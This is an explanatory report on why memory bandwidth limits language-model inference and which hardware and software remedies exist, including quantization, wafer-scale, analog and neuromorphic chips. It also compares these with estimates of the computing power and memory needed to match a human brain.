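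Small batches waste energy on arithmetic as well. The A100's matrix units work on blocks of a fixed size and fill any empty rows with zeros. When Karfakis and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight model with few users, the chip performed up to 64 times as many operations as it needed. The extra operations didn't slow the chip down, because memory access limited its speed, but they took up to a fifth of the energy it used above idle.

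### Whether the gap is still growing

At Hot Chips in August 2026, the memory maker Micron said that the arithmetic speed of AI chips grows about threefold every two years, while HBM bandwidth grows less than twofold, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). If this continued for ten years, arithmetic speed would grow by a factor of about 243 and bandwidth by at most 32. The corner of the roofline would then rise by a factor of at least 7.6, which on the assumed chip means from 500 operations per byte to at least about 3,800.

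Micron sells HBM and has an obvious interest in the subject, but past GPU trends support the same conclusion. Ma and Patterson report that NVIDIA's GPUs became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their bandwidth grew only 17-fold. Some of the growth in advertised AI speed, though, comes from using numbers with fewer bits, which also take fewer bytes to move. To that extent, the practical gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth grows more slowly than the advertised figures suggest.

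Bandwidth has also become more expensive. Ma and Patterson found that the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks of denser chips are harder to make. Over roughly the same period, the price of ordinary memory fell by about half.

Faster arithmetic can still help in decode, even though memory is usually the limit. Karfakis and colleagues modeled DeepSeek-V3 on 144 A100s and doubled one feature of the chips at a time. With the software settings unchanged, no upgrade saved more than 6% of the energy per token. When they chose the best settings for each upgrade, doubling the bandwidth saved 26% and doubling the arithmetic speed saved 31%, because faster arithmetic allowed bigger batches within the same time limit. The A100 has much less arithmetic speed relative to its bandwidth than newer GPUs, so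 the result probably wouldn't hold for all of them.

### How fast a model could write

A company can get more bandwidth by spreading a model over many chips, since each reads only its own share of the weights. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculated how far this can go. Their study, called LIMINAL, comes from NVIDIA's research division and uses a simple formula for the time per token:

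T = max(arithmetic time, memory time) + exposed delay

The exposed delay is mostly time that chips spend combining their results. The study assumes perfect software and perfectly timed memory requests, so real systems will be slower.

Its basic chip has about half the arithmetic speed and half the bandwidth of the chip in the example above. With 128 of them, Llama-3 405B could generate at most about 750 tokens per second for one user. At one byte per weight, the chips together read 405 gigabytes at 512 terabytes per second, which takes 0.8 milliseconds. They also combine results three times in each of the model's 126 layers, at 1.5 microseconds each time, which adds nearly 0.6 milliseconds. The total is about 1.4 milliseconds per token, which roughly accounts for the limit. Even with infinitely fast memory, the time spent combining results would limit the model to about 1,760 tokens per second.

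Newer kinds of memory and faster links between chips could together raise the speed to between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens per second on long texts. Davies and colleagues think reaching 10,000 tokens per second would require changes to the models, such as fewer weights, shorter contexts, or a way to write several tokens at once.

Memory capacity is also a problem, since serving 32 users of Llama-3 405B, each with a text of 64,000 tokens, takes at least 881 gigabytes. At that batch size, the model performs about 42 operations per byte moved on long texts, and DeepSeek-V3 performs about 90. The basic chip would need more than 560 to keep its arithmetic units busy. In a few cases, such as DeepSeek-V3 with short texts and large batches, arithmetic is the limit instead.

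### Speed, money or ability

In decode, a company can choose to some extent whether the memory limit reduces each user's speed or raises the cost per token. If the assumed chip rents for $3 an hour and serves one user, that user gets about 110 tokens a second, and a million tokens cost about $7.30. With 250 users and 4,096-token conversations, a million tokens cost about 10 cents, but each user gets only 34 tokens a second. LIMINAL shows that a small loss of speed can bring a large gain in efficiency. For Llama-3 70B with short texts, slowing each user down from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second allows nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt.

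Slow data movement doesn't directly affect what a model can work out. Faster memory would give the same answer sooner. Language models reached their present abilities on machines with this limit, and Claude ran on such machines when it contributed to the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. If data movement were the main thing keeping AI below human level, we would expect systems to solve problems correctly but too slowly or expensively to be useful. Some do, but data movement doesn't explain why models need so much more text than people do, or why they don't keep learning on the job.

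Moving data does affect ability indirectly, however. A model that reasons for 100,000 tokens before answering takes almost 15 minutes at 114 tokens a second. Running more copies doesn't shorten one chain of reasoning, because each token depends on those before it. When developers train a model with rewards, they have to wait for such attempts to finish before using the results to improve it, so slow decode also slows research. Some designers have also accepted slightly worse models to get smaller caches.

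When a task has a deadline, a model's ability to do it depends partly on speed. If a robot controlled by the 70-billion-weight model must generate 50 tokens to choose an action, the choice takes 0.44 seconds, longer than a cup takes to fall from a table to the floor. A model with a tenth of the weights could generate the tokens in 0.044 seconds, but it would probably be worse at interpreting the scene.

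## Whether other machine designs remove the limit

Proposed remedies for the memory limit range from programs that fetch less data to chips that do arithmetic inside the memory. Several need no new hardware, and developers already use most of those.

### Fetching less with the same chips

Developers can store each weight in fewer bits. Four bits allow 16 values, so a group of weights might use −0.8, −0.7 and so on up to 0.7, and a weight of 0.34 is rounded to 0.3. In the last section's example, storing each weight in four bits instead of one byte would double the speed for one user, from 114 tokens per second to about 229.

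Patel and Singh report that a method called GPTQ can round the weights of a 175-billion-weight model to three or four bits each in a few GPU-hours, with minimal loss of accuracy. The numbers that pass between layers are harder to shorten. In models with more than about 7 billion weights, a few of these numbers are around a hundred times larger than the rest, and an 8-bit scale wide enough to include them leaves only one or two of its 256 levels for ordinary values. The savings are also limited, because going from 16 bits to 4 is a fourfold reduction and another would leave only one bit per weight.

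Mixture-of-experts models read only some of their weights for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 120 billion weights but uses 5.1 billion at a time, so at four bits per weight, generating a token for one user requires reading about 2.6 gigabytes instead of 60. The system must still hold all the weights in memory, because the next token may need any of them. Ma and Patterson note that this design lets developers build much larger models for a modest increase in training cost, but makes inference harder because it requires more memory and communication. Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). Even at four bits each, they would fill more than seven GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory apiece.

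In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all together, as if they were part of a prompt. If the large model accepts three of them, it has read its weights once instead of three times. Patel and Singh explain that the method doesn't change the distribution of the output. The arithmetic done on rejected drafts is wasted, which matters little with few users but a great deal when the chip is already busy.

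*XQUANT* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) reduces the key-value cache by recomputing part of it. Each layer of a transformer multiplies its input by two tables of weights to get the keys and values. Normally the chip stores both results. With XQuant, it stores only the input, rounded to a few bits, and repeats the multiplication whenever it needs the keys and values. Storing one list instead of two halves the memory, and rounding the inputs loses less accuracy than rounding the keys and values.

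With an ordinary 16-bit cache, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.47 on Wikipedia text. Storing each layer's input in 4 bits instead shrank the cache to 13% of its original size and raised perplexity only to 5.54. Rounding the keys and values themselves to a similar total size raised perplexity to 6.42. A second version stores the differences between one layer's input and the next, which are small because each layer slightly changes what it receives. This version cut the cache to a tenth of its original size and raised perplexity by just 0.01.

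Newer models such as Llama-3.1-8B gain less because several heads share keys and values, so storing the full input would take twice as much memory as storing the keys and values together. Tomar and colleagues therefore compress the input first, which makes the cache the same size as with ordinary rounding but more accurate. At two bits, perplexity was 7.74, compared with 9.95 for ordinary rounding and 6.24 with no rounding.

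XQuant requires a lot of arithmetic, because the chip recomputes the keys and values of every earlier token each time it writes a new one. Tomar and colleagues calculate that an H100 can do this while it waits for the weights, as long as the text is shorter than about 2,300 tokens for Llama-2-7B or 40,600 for Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the memory savings and the accuracy, but only modeled the effect on speed. Their calculation also implies that these limits apply to the combined text of all the users in a batch, since the users share one reading of the weights. XQuant and batching use the same idle arithmetic units, so a company that already serves many users has less to gain from recomputing.

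### Memory closer to the processor

Ma and Patterson think chips with enormous arithmetic capacity are poorly suited to decode, and they recommend research on four changes to memory and networks.

High-bandwidth flash would stack flash memory, the kind in phones and solid-state drives, the way manufacturers now stack HBM. A stack would hold an estimated 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for a current HBM stack, and deliver about the same 1.6 terabytes per second while using up to twice the power. Each read would take microseconds instead of tens of nanoseconds and fetch at least 4,096 bytes. Flash also wears out when rewritten often, so it could hold weights but not the key-value cache, which grows with every token.

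This remedy adds capacity but not bandwidth. Reading a full HBM stack once takes about 29 milliseconds, while reading a full flash stack would take about 310 milliseconds. A dense model that filled its flash would therefore generate only about three tokens per second for each user. The remedy suits mixture-of-experts models, which store many weights but read few of them at a time. Such a model could also fit on fewer chips, which would reduce the time spent on communication between them.

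Another proposal is to put small processors next to the memory. Ma and Patterson distinguish processing *in* memory, where the processor is on the memory chip, from processing *near* memory, where it is on a separate chip close by. Processing in memory offers 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, and processing near memory offers 2 to 5 times. They still prefer processing near memory for data centers. A processor on a memory chip can work efficiently only on the 32 to 64 megabytes beside it, so programmers would have to cut a language model into thousands of pieces that rarely interact. Processors made with memory-manufacturing methods are also slower, and they take up space that could hold data.

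The third proposal is to stack processors and memory, joined by thousands of short vertical connections through the chips. Putting a processor in the bottom layer of an HBM stack would leave the bandwidth unchanged but cut the power needed to move data by a factor of two or three. Custom designs could have wider connections and more bandwidth. Stacks are harder to cool because they have less surface than chips laid side by side. One solution is to run the processor slowly, which works for decode because it needs little arithmetic.

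The fourth is to build networks for low delay. Data could pass through fewer switches between chips, and the switches could add up partial results instead of sending them all to a processor. This would reduce the delay that Davies and colleagues calculated for combining results across chips.

Most of this is still a research program, but memory makers have built chips that process data in memory. Patel and Singh report that a prototype from SK Hynix generated about 330 tokens per second for one user with the 6.7-billion-weight model OPT-6.7B. The upper bound for an H200 GPU is similar, because at two bytes per weight it could read the same model about 360 times a second, although real systems fall short of that bound. Research designs usually use the memory chips only for the key-value cache, where batching doesn't help, and leave the rest to a GPU. The reported gains for one such design,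 AttAcc, were up to 2.8-fold in speed and 2.7-fold in energy efficiency on a 175-billion-weight model.

### Weights that stay on the chip

Some designers put all the weights in SRAM, the fast memory built into processor chips, so that nothing has to come from HBM. But SRAM needs six transistors for each bit, which takes up so much space that a chip can hold very little of it.

IBM's NorthPole chip has 256 cores, each with its own memory beside its arithmetic units, and 224 megabytes of memory in total. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-weight model across 84 cards, with one chip on each, passing each token's data from card to card. The system served 28 users at once, took 2.8 milliseconds per token for each user, and used 10 kilowatts. The model had 4-bit weights, and after two weeks of extra training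 on eight H100s, it matched the original model's average score on 19 tests.

DeBole and colleagues give no GPU result for comparison, so this is a rough estimate. An H200 serving 28 users of a similar model at one byte per weight would read about 12 gigabytes per token, including the caches, which takes 2.5 milliseconds. With the 2 milliseconds of overhead that Long and colleagues found on the H100, each token would take about 4.5 milliseconds. A server with eight H200s draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per GPU. Divided among the 28 users, that comes to roughly 0.2 joules per token, compared with nearly 1 joule for NorthPole. On this estimate, NorthPole is about 1.6 times as fast for each user but needs about five times the energy per token. The comparison isn't entirely fair to NorthPole's design, because its manufacturing process is several generations older.

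Idle cards are probably the main reason for the poor energy figure. With 28 tokens moving through more than 80 cards in sequence, about two thirds of the cards are idle at any moment. More users would keep them busy, but there is no memory left for more conversations. When DeBole and colleagues doubled the conversation length, they had to halve the number of users to 14.

NorthPole works much better with small models. A 3-billion-weight model fit on 16 cards and produced 28,356 tokens per second, while the cards drew 672 watts. A 120-billion-weight model would need 440 cards in 28 servers.

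Cerebras makes a processor from a whole silicon wafer, which other manufacturers would cut into dozens of chips. The current version has 900,000 cores, 44 gigabytes of SRAM and a total memory bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second, over 4,000 times that of an H200. *MeshRT* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents software for these wafers and compares them with H200s, using 20 GPUs per wafer so that both sides have about the same power. The table gives the wafers' advantage in generating answers. A figure below 1 means that the GPUs did better.

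| Model | Wafers | Speed per user, small batches | Energy efficiency, small batches | Speed per user, large batches | Energy efficiency, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 6 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

The wafers were always several times faster for each user, but their large energy advantage nearly disappeared with large batches. These results are partly estimates, because He and colleagues measured parts of each model on real wafers and calculated the speed of the whole model from them. They scaled up the GPU results by assuming that 20 GPUs do exactly 20 times the work of one, which favors the GPUs, and calculated energy use from the machines' power ratings.

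When reading prompts in large batches, the GPUs processed 9 to 22 times as many tokens per second as the wafer, because this stage, called prefill, needs arithmetic more than bandwidth and the wafer's cores are simple. A company could avoid this problem by reading prompts on GPUs and generating answers on wafers.

Memory capacity is also a problem for wafers. At four bits per weight, GPT-OSS-120B takes about 60 gigabytes, which can fit on one H200 GPU. It should also fit on two wafers, but He and colleagues needed eight, partly because each core keeps its own copy of the whole program in its 48 kilobytes of memory.

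Makers can add external memory, but then the chip again has to fetch the weights from outside. Reddi's *MLSYS·IM* models a wafer that reads a 360-gigabyte model from external memory at an assumed 1.2 terabytes per second. Each token takes 300 milliseconds for one user, 14 times as long as on five H100s. The wafer becomes efficient only when tens of thousands of requests share each read of the weights. Ma and Patterson point out that Cerebras and Groq, another maker of SRAM-based chips, both began without external memory and later had to add it.

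Even with every weight on the wafer, the cores use energy to read SRAM. *Ouroboros* (2026) criticizes existing wafer designs for this and proposes doing the arithmetic inside the SRAM.

### A grid that multiplies

Analog in-memory computing takes this idea furthest. Like Mead's circuits, it multiplies and adds with electric currents, but its memory devices sit in a grid, one wherever a row crosses a column. Each device stores a weight as its conductance, which is how easily current flows through it. The inputs arrive as voltages on the rows, and the total current in each column is one output.

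Suppose the two rows carry 0.2 and 0.1 volts. The devices in the first column have conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens, and those in the second have 20 and 5.

- First column: 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 5 microamperes.
- Second column: 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.5 microamperes.

The grid has multiplied a list of inputs by a table of weights in one step, without moving any weights. A grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns would do a million multiplications in one step. Conductance can't be negative, so engineers usually represent each weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices.

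One difficulty is noise. The devices differ from one another, as Mead's transistors do, and their conductance may also drift with time and temperature. Neural networks tolerate small errors fairly well, especially if developers train them with artificial noise.

Conversion often takes more power and space than the multiplication. The rest of the computer is digital, so circuits have to turn numbers into voltages at the rows and currents back into numbers at the columns. An exact sum of 1,000 products of 8-bit numbers can need up to 26 bits. An 8-bit converter keeps only the top eight, and a more precise one takes more space and power. A large grid needs fewer conversions per multiplication, with 2,000 conversions for a million multiplications, but its long wires lose voltage and add errors. Patel and Singh describe a similar problem in chips that multiply with light, where the converters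 use most of the energy and space. Those chips also have to keep their weights in electronic memory, because there is no practical optical memory.

The third difficulty is that many of these devices are slow to rewrite and wear out after too many changes. This doesn't matter much for a finished model's weights, but a transformer calculates new keys and values for every token, and training changes all the weights repeatedly. Designers can use digital circuits for attention, but those circuits then need their own memory and bandwidth for the key-value cache. Every weight also needs its own device, so a bigger model needs more chips, as with SRAM.

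The largest demonstrations of analog chips have run networks far smaller than a modern language model. In 2023 IBM researchers described in Nature an analog chip with 35 million memory devices. They used five of these chips to run a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights, and its accuracy came close to that of ordinary software. The language model Kimi K3 has about 60,000 times as many weights.

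### Chips that work in spikes

Neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi 2 copy another feature of the brain. Their units send a brief signal, called a spike, only when their input passes a threshold. If a unit has 1,000 inputs and only 20 of them spike, the chip adds up those 20 weights and skips the rest. It doesn't have to multiply, because a spike is either there or not. Each unit's weights are stored beside it, so they travel only a short distance.

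The savings depend on most units being silent. Developers also have to convert an ordinary network first, since its units pass on numbers like 0.37 rather than spikes. They usually do this by letting a unit spike in 37 of 100 time steps, but then the chip needs many steps to do what a GPU does in one. They can instead train a spiking network directly, which is harder because a spike is all or nothing and backpropagation needs outputs that change gradually. They get around this by treating the threshold as a smooth curve during training.

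A Loihi 2 chip holds up to a million units and 120 million connections. If each connection stored one weight, Kimi K3 would need more than 23,000 of these chips. Intel's largest system, Hala Point, has 1,152.

The software is further behind than the hardware. SpikeGPT, the first fully spiking model that generates text, has up to 216 million weights. According to a figure cited by Patel and Singh, it uses about a fifth of the energy of a conventional model when run on hardware that takes advantage of silent units. They call neuromorphic computing a promising research direction but say that no current neuromorphic chip can run a frontier-scale language model. The most likely early use of neuromorphic computing is in small battery-powered devices.

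### Batching and the brain's advantage

Much of the enthusiasm for such chips comes from the fact that a brain runs on 20 watts. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs* (a MAC is a multiplication followed by an addition), points out that comparing power alone ignores how much work gets done. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a brain uses roughly 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on current GPUs used clearly less energy per word.

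GPUs achieve this by batching. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token with a simple formula:

E = m + k / b

Here k is the energy needed to load the weights once, b is the number of requests that share the loading, and m is the energy each token needs for itself. In the last section's example of a 70-billion-weight model on A100 hardware, k was 7.3 joules and m about 0.1. With one user, a word of two tokens takes nearly 15 joules, more than twice the brain's figure. With 250 users it takes about 0.26. (These figures leave out the key-value cache and the chip's idle power.)

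Batching removes much of the waste that brain-inspired chips are meant to avoid, at least in a data center with many users. The results for wafers from He and colleagues show the same pattern.

Joules per word is a crude measure, as Olin-Ammentorp admits. A brain also sees, hears and keeps the body running while it talks, and a language model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning to answer a question that a person answers in one sentence. By a second estimate, which counts operations instead of words, the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per second per watt. Most of the 170 AI chips in the survey that Olin-Ammentorp used are below even the lower figure, though some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach it.

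The brain's advantage is much clearer in memory. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that its connections store between 59 and 590 terabytes, 200 to 2,000 times as much as the largest chip in the survey. The brain also works efficiently on one stream of thought at a time, without waiting to process many requests together (batching). A household robot has one stream of input too, and it can't wait for requests from 250 other robots using the same model, so a chip that is efficient without batching would be far more useful in a robot than in a data center.

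### Which designs have reached the frontier

Many of the largest models already use low-precision weights and mixtures of experts. Among the more unusual machines, only SRAM-based ones have run models of that size. In August 2026 Cerebras announced that its wafers were running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for selected customers at up to 750 tokens per second (Er et al., 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*). The company's page also cites an OpenAI figure of up to 14 times the standard speed.

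Cerebras had already put Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, on its wafers. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reported 981 tokens per second, nearly seven times the speed of GPU-based services. Cerebras stores the model at four bits per weight, so the weights alone would fill at least twelve wafers.

GPUs can also generate text quickly. In October 2026 OpenAI began offering a fast version of its newer GPT-6 Astra on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA's Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that it runs at up to eight times the standard speed. These figures show that customers who will pay for speed can get a good deal of it on GPUs, but they don't show which hardware is better, because the two OpenAI models differ.

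Nobody has publicly reported training a frontier-scale model on wafer-scale chips, NorthPole, analog grids or neuromorphic chips. NorthPole is built only for inference. SRAM is also poorly suited to training, which needs several times as much memory as the weights alone and depends less on memory bandwidth. Google and Amazon train leading models on their own chips, but those chips keep the weights in HBM, as GPUs do.

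### New abilities or cheaper ones

Nearly all these remedies would let a company run the same models faster or more cheaply. A model has the same weights on a wafer as on a GPU, so its answers should be equally good. Rounding the weights or the cache makes the answers slightly worse, if it has any effect.

More speed can still make new uses possible. At 750 tokens per second, the last section's 15-minute chain of reasoning would take just over two minutes. A programmer might wait two minutes for an answer, but would probably go and do something else for 15. More memory could help too. If high-bandwidth flash works, developers could afford to run much larger mixture-of-experts models, which might well be more capable. But the added ability would come from training the larger models rather than from the flash itself.

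Olin-Ammentorp thinks neuromorphic engineers should stop competing to make multiplication more efficient, which chip companies are already working hard to do, and look for abilities that data centers lack. The most important is learning on the spot, as people do when they change a small part of what they know after a single experience.

A chip that stores its weights beside its arithmetic units seems well suited to this kind of learning, and Loihi 2 already supports some of it. But Olin-Ammentorp also says that nobody has found a selective, efficient and effective way to update a large language model. Forward-forward has not provided one, and a chip that can change its weights efficiently is of little use until somebody knows which weights to change.

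## How much hardware a human-level system needs

The brain is the only working example of human-level intelligence, and researchers have to estimate its computing power indirectly. Published estimates range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second. Much of this range arises because researchers are estimating different things. A program that does what the brain does needs far less computation than a simulation of every molecule in it.

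### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because people understood its job fairly well and had written robot-vision programs that did something similar. His 1998 calculation has three steps:

1. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina, and each one signals an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a whole image takes 100 million.
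2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

This is about a hundred times Moravec's 1976 figure, a million PDP-10s.

The third step is the weakest. By Moravec's own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neuron count instead of volume would have given 10¹². Volume may well be the fairer measure, because neurons in most of the brain are bigger than those in the retina and have more connections, but nobody has shown that computation is proportional to volume.

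Moravec checked his estimate of the whole brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, and its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he gave no separate evidence for that fraction, and a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

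### Counting synapses

Most other estimates start from synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. When a neuron fires, it sends a spike to all its synapses, and each synapse pushes the receiving neuron closer to firing or further from it. The calculation is:

FLOP per second = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

The fullest treatment is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Its low and high cases are:

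| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

One FLOP per spike is enough if all that matters is how strongly the spike affects the receiving neuron, because a computer can represent that with one addition. The high case allows for complications, such as the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds. One engineer allotted 40 FLOP to modeling that rise and fade alone.

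Older estimates disagree in large part because they assume different firing rates. Kurzweil once assumed 100 trillion connections that each performed 200 calculations a second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. But by one calculation that Carlsmith cites, neurons averaging 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. At 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, Kurzweil's connections would perform only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ calculations a second.

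The formula also leaves out the computation that determines when a neuron fires. A simple model of this takes up to 13,000 FLOP per second for each neuron, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic from physiology, takes about 1.2 million. For 100 billion neurons, these come to about 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Some neural networks trained to predict the firing of a single cell take between 10 million and 10 billion FLOP per second. If every neuron needed 10 billion, the whole brain would need 10²¹.

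Carlsmith's main argument for the models that need less computation is that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduces those signals can ignore the rest of the chemistry. This is convincing, but nobody knows how accurately a program would have to reproduce the signals. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers have also applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, an old chip whose design engineers know completely, and failed to work out how it processes information.

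There is too little evidence to prove how much of the brain's detail a model needs, so a lot depends on where people start. Some neuroscientists start with a simple model and ask for proof that it needs more detail, while others start with the brain's full complexity and ask for proof that a model can leave anything out.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and saw less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. The upper figure is consistent with a physical limit on erasing information. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 10²² bits a second. Carlsmith, a philosopher, warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned toward low numbers.

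By the central estimate, the hardware for a human-level system is already common. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022, at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be precise enough. If arithmetic were all that mattered, there would already be an enormous hardware overhang.

### Measuring communication instead

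AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried a measure that depends on moving information rather than calculating with it. In a standard supercomputer test, the machine builds a network of points joined by lines, called edges, and then searches it. Its score is the number of edges it follows each second, or traversed edges per second (TEPS). A brain can't run the test, but it is a network, and each spike that crosses a synapse can count as one traversed edge.

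Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, multiplied 180 to 320 trillion synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and estimated that the brain performs between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second (TEPS). Sequoia, the best supercomputer on the TEPS benchmark, reached 2.3 × 10¹³, so the brain was between about as fast and about thirty times as fast. Renting hardware that matched the brain would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. If prices fell tenfold every four years, as Grace guessed, the cost would reach $100 an hour, the pay of a well-paid person, between 2022 and 2029.

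For the brain, this method repeats the synapse count with nearly the same inputs, so it isn't independent confirmation. Its test for computers is new, and machines that calculate quickly but move data slowly do worse on it.

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) used the brain's TEPS to estimate when hardware would match the brain at equal cost. It converted the TEPS figure to 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, using the ratio of the two measures in existing computers. Three years of continuous work at $100 an hour costs $2.6 million, so hardware would match the brain at equal cost when a dollar bought 4 billion to 130 billion FLOP per second. In 2017 a dollar bought 0.3 billion to 30 billion. Because the two ranges overlapped, AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that hardware had already reached this point, a 45% chance that it would do so between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that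 it would take longer.

Prices have fallen a long way since then. At $3 an hour for the chip assumed in the earlier sections, $100 rents 33 chips for an hour, and together they perform 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. That is within AI Impacts' range for the brain, but below the top of it. However, computers' arithmetic has sped up more than their movement of data, so a conversion based on older computers overstates what new ones can do.

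### Why memory is harder to match than arithmetic

A rough example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A network with 100 trillion synapses, each stored in one byte and used once a second for a single operation, would need 100 terabytes of memory, 100 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and 10¹⁴ operations per second. The chip is the same as before, with an assumed 200 gigabytes of memory.

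| | The network needs | One chip provides | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10¹⁴ operations per second | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 1/40 |
| Bandwidth | 100 terabytes per second | 8 | about 12 |
| Capacity | 100 terabytes | 0.2 | 500 |

These numbers are approximate. At half a byte per synapse, 250 chips would be enough, while Olin-Ammentorp's estimate of 59 to 590 terabytes for the brain's storage would require between 300 and 3,000. But the rows would stay in the same order even if the numbers were quite far off. The company would have to buy 500 chips to hold the weights, even though one fortieth of a chip could do the arithmetic.

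Moravec estimated the brain's memory by giving each of its 100 trillion synapses one byte. The resulting 100 million megabytes matched the 100 million MIPS he had estimated from the retina. Computers had kept to about one megabyte per MIPS throughout their history, and brains seemed to follow the same rule. By that rule, a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second should have 4,000 terabytes of memory. The assumed chip has a 20,000th of that, a gap Moravec didn't expect.

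People who simulate brains have run into the same problem. Eugene Izhikevich, who built a large brain simulation, didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program had to recompute the simulated brain's connections at every time step. Carlsmith's report leaves out memory and bandwidth to isolate the arithmetic, and he says it therefore can't show which real computers could match a person. Adam Marblestone, one of the experts in the report, also warned that a standard von Neumann machine might add a lot of overhead.

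A company with enough work can use much of the arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be wasted. Ignoring the working memory each copy would need, the 500 chips could do the calculations for 20,000 copies of the network, and identical copies can share one set of weights, as in batching. Sharing works less well if the copies keep learning on the job, as people do, because their weights would diverge and each copy would need memory for its own changes. So an AI that learned as people do might need much more memory hardware per copy than today's models.

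### Running a system and training one

The estimates above are for running an existing system. Training one takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute needed to train AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That target is close to human-level AI but not quite the same. She calculated how much compute training would take if each of several quantities from biology, which she called anchors, were the right guide.

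- **A human lifetime.** A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Perhaps an AI could learn as much from the same amount.
- **A brain-sized neural network.** The AI runs at roughly the speed of a brain but learns as inefficiently as today's neural networks. Cotra gave versions of this anchor most of the weight.
- **The genome.** The AI has about as many weights as the human genome has bytes, but each trial takes very long, because evolution tests genes over whole lives.
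- **Evolution.** Training repeats the computation of all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The computation needed to train a brain-sized network depends mostly on how long the system must act before it gets feedback on its performance. Suppose, for illustration, that a model uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and needs 10¹⁴ trials. If each trial lasts a second, as when a model predicts the next few words, training takes 10³⁰ FLOP. If each trial lasts a thousand seconds, about the time it takes to write and test a short program, training takes 10³³ FLOP. If each trial is a twelve-day project, training takes about 10³⁶ FLOP. Nobody knew in 2020 which kind of trial would be necessary, so Cotra's forecast covered many decades.

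Developers now usually keep the size of their training runs secret. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ operations, over fifty million times as many as GPT-1 in 2018. The research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest run it knows of.

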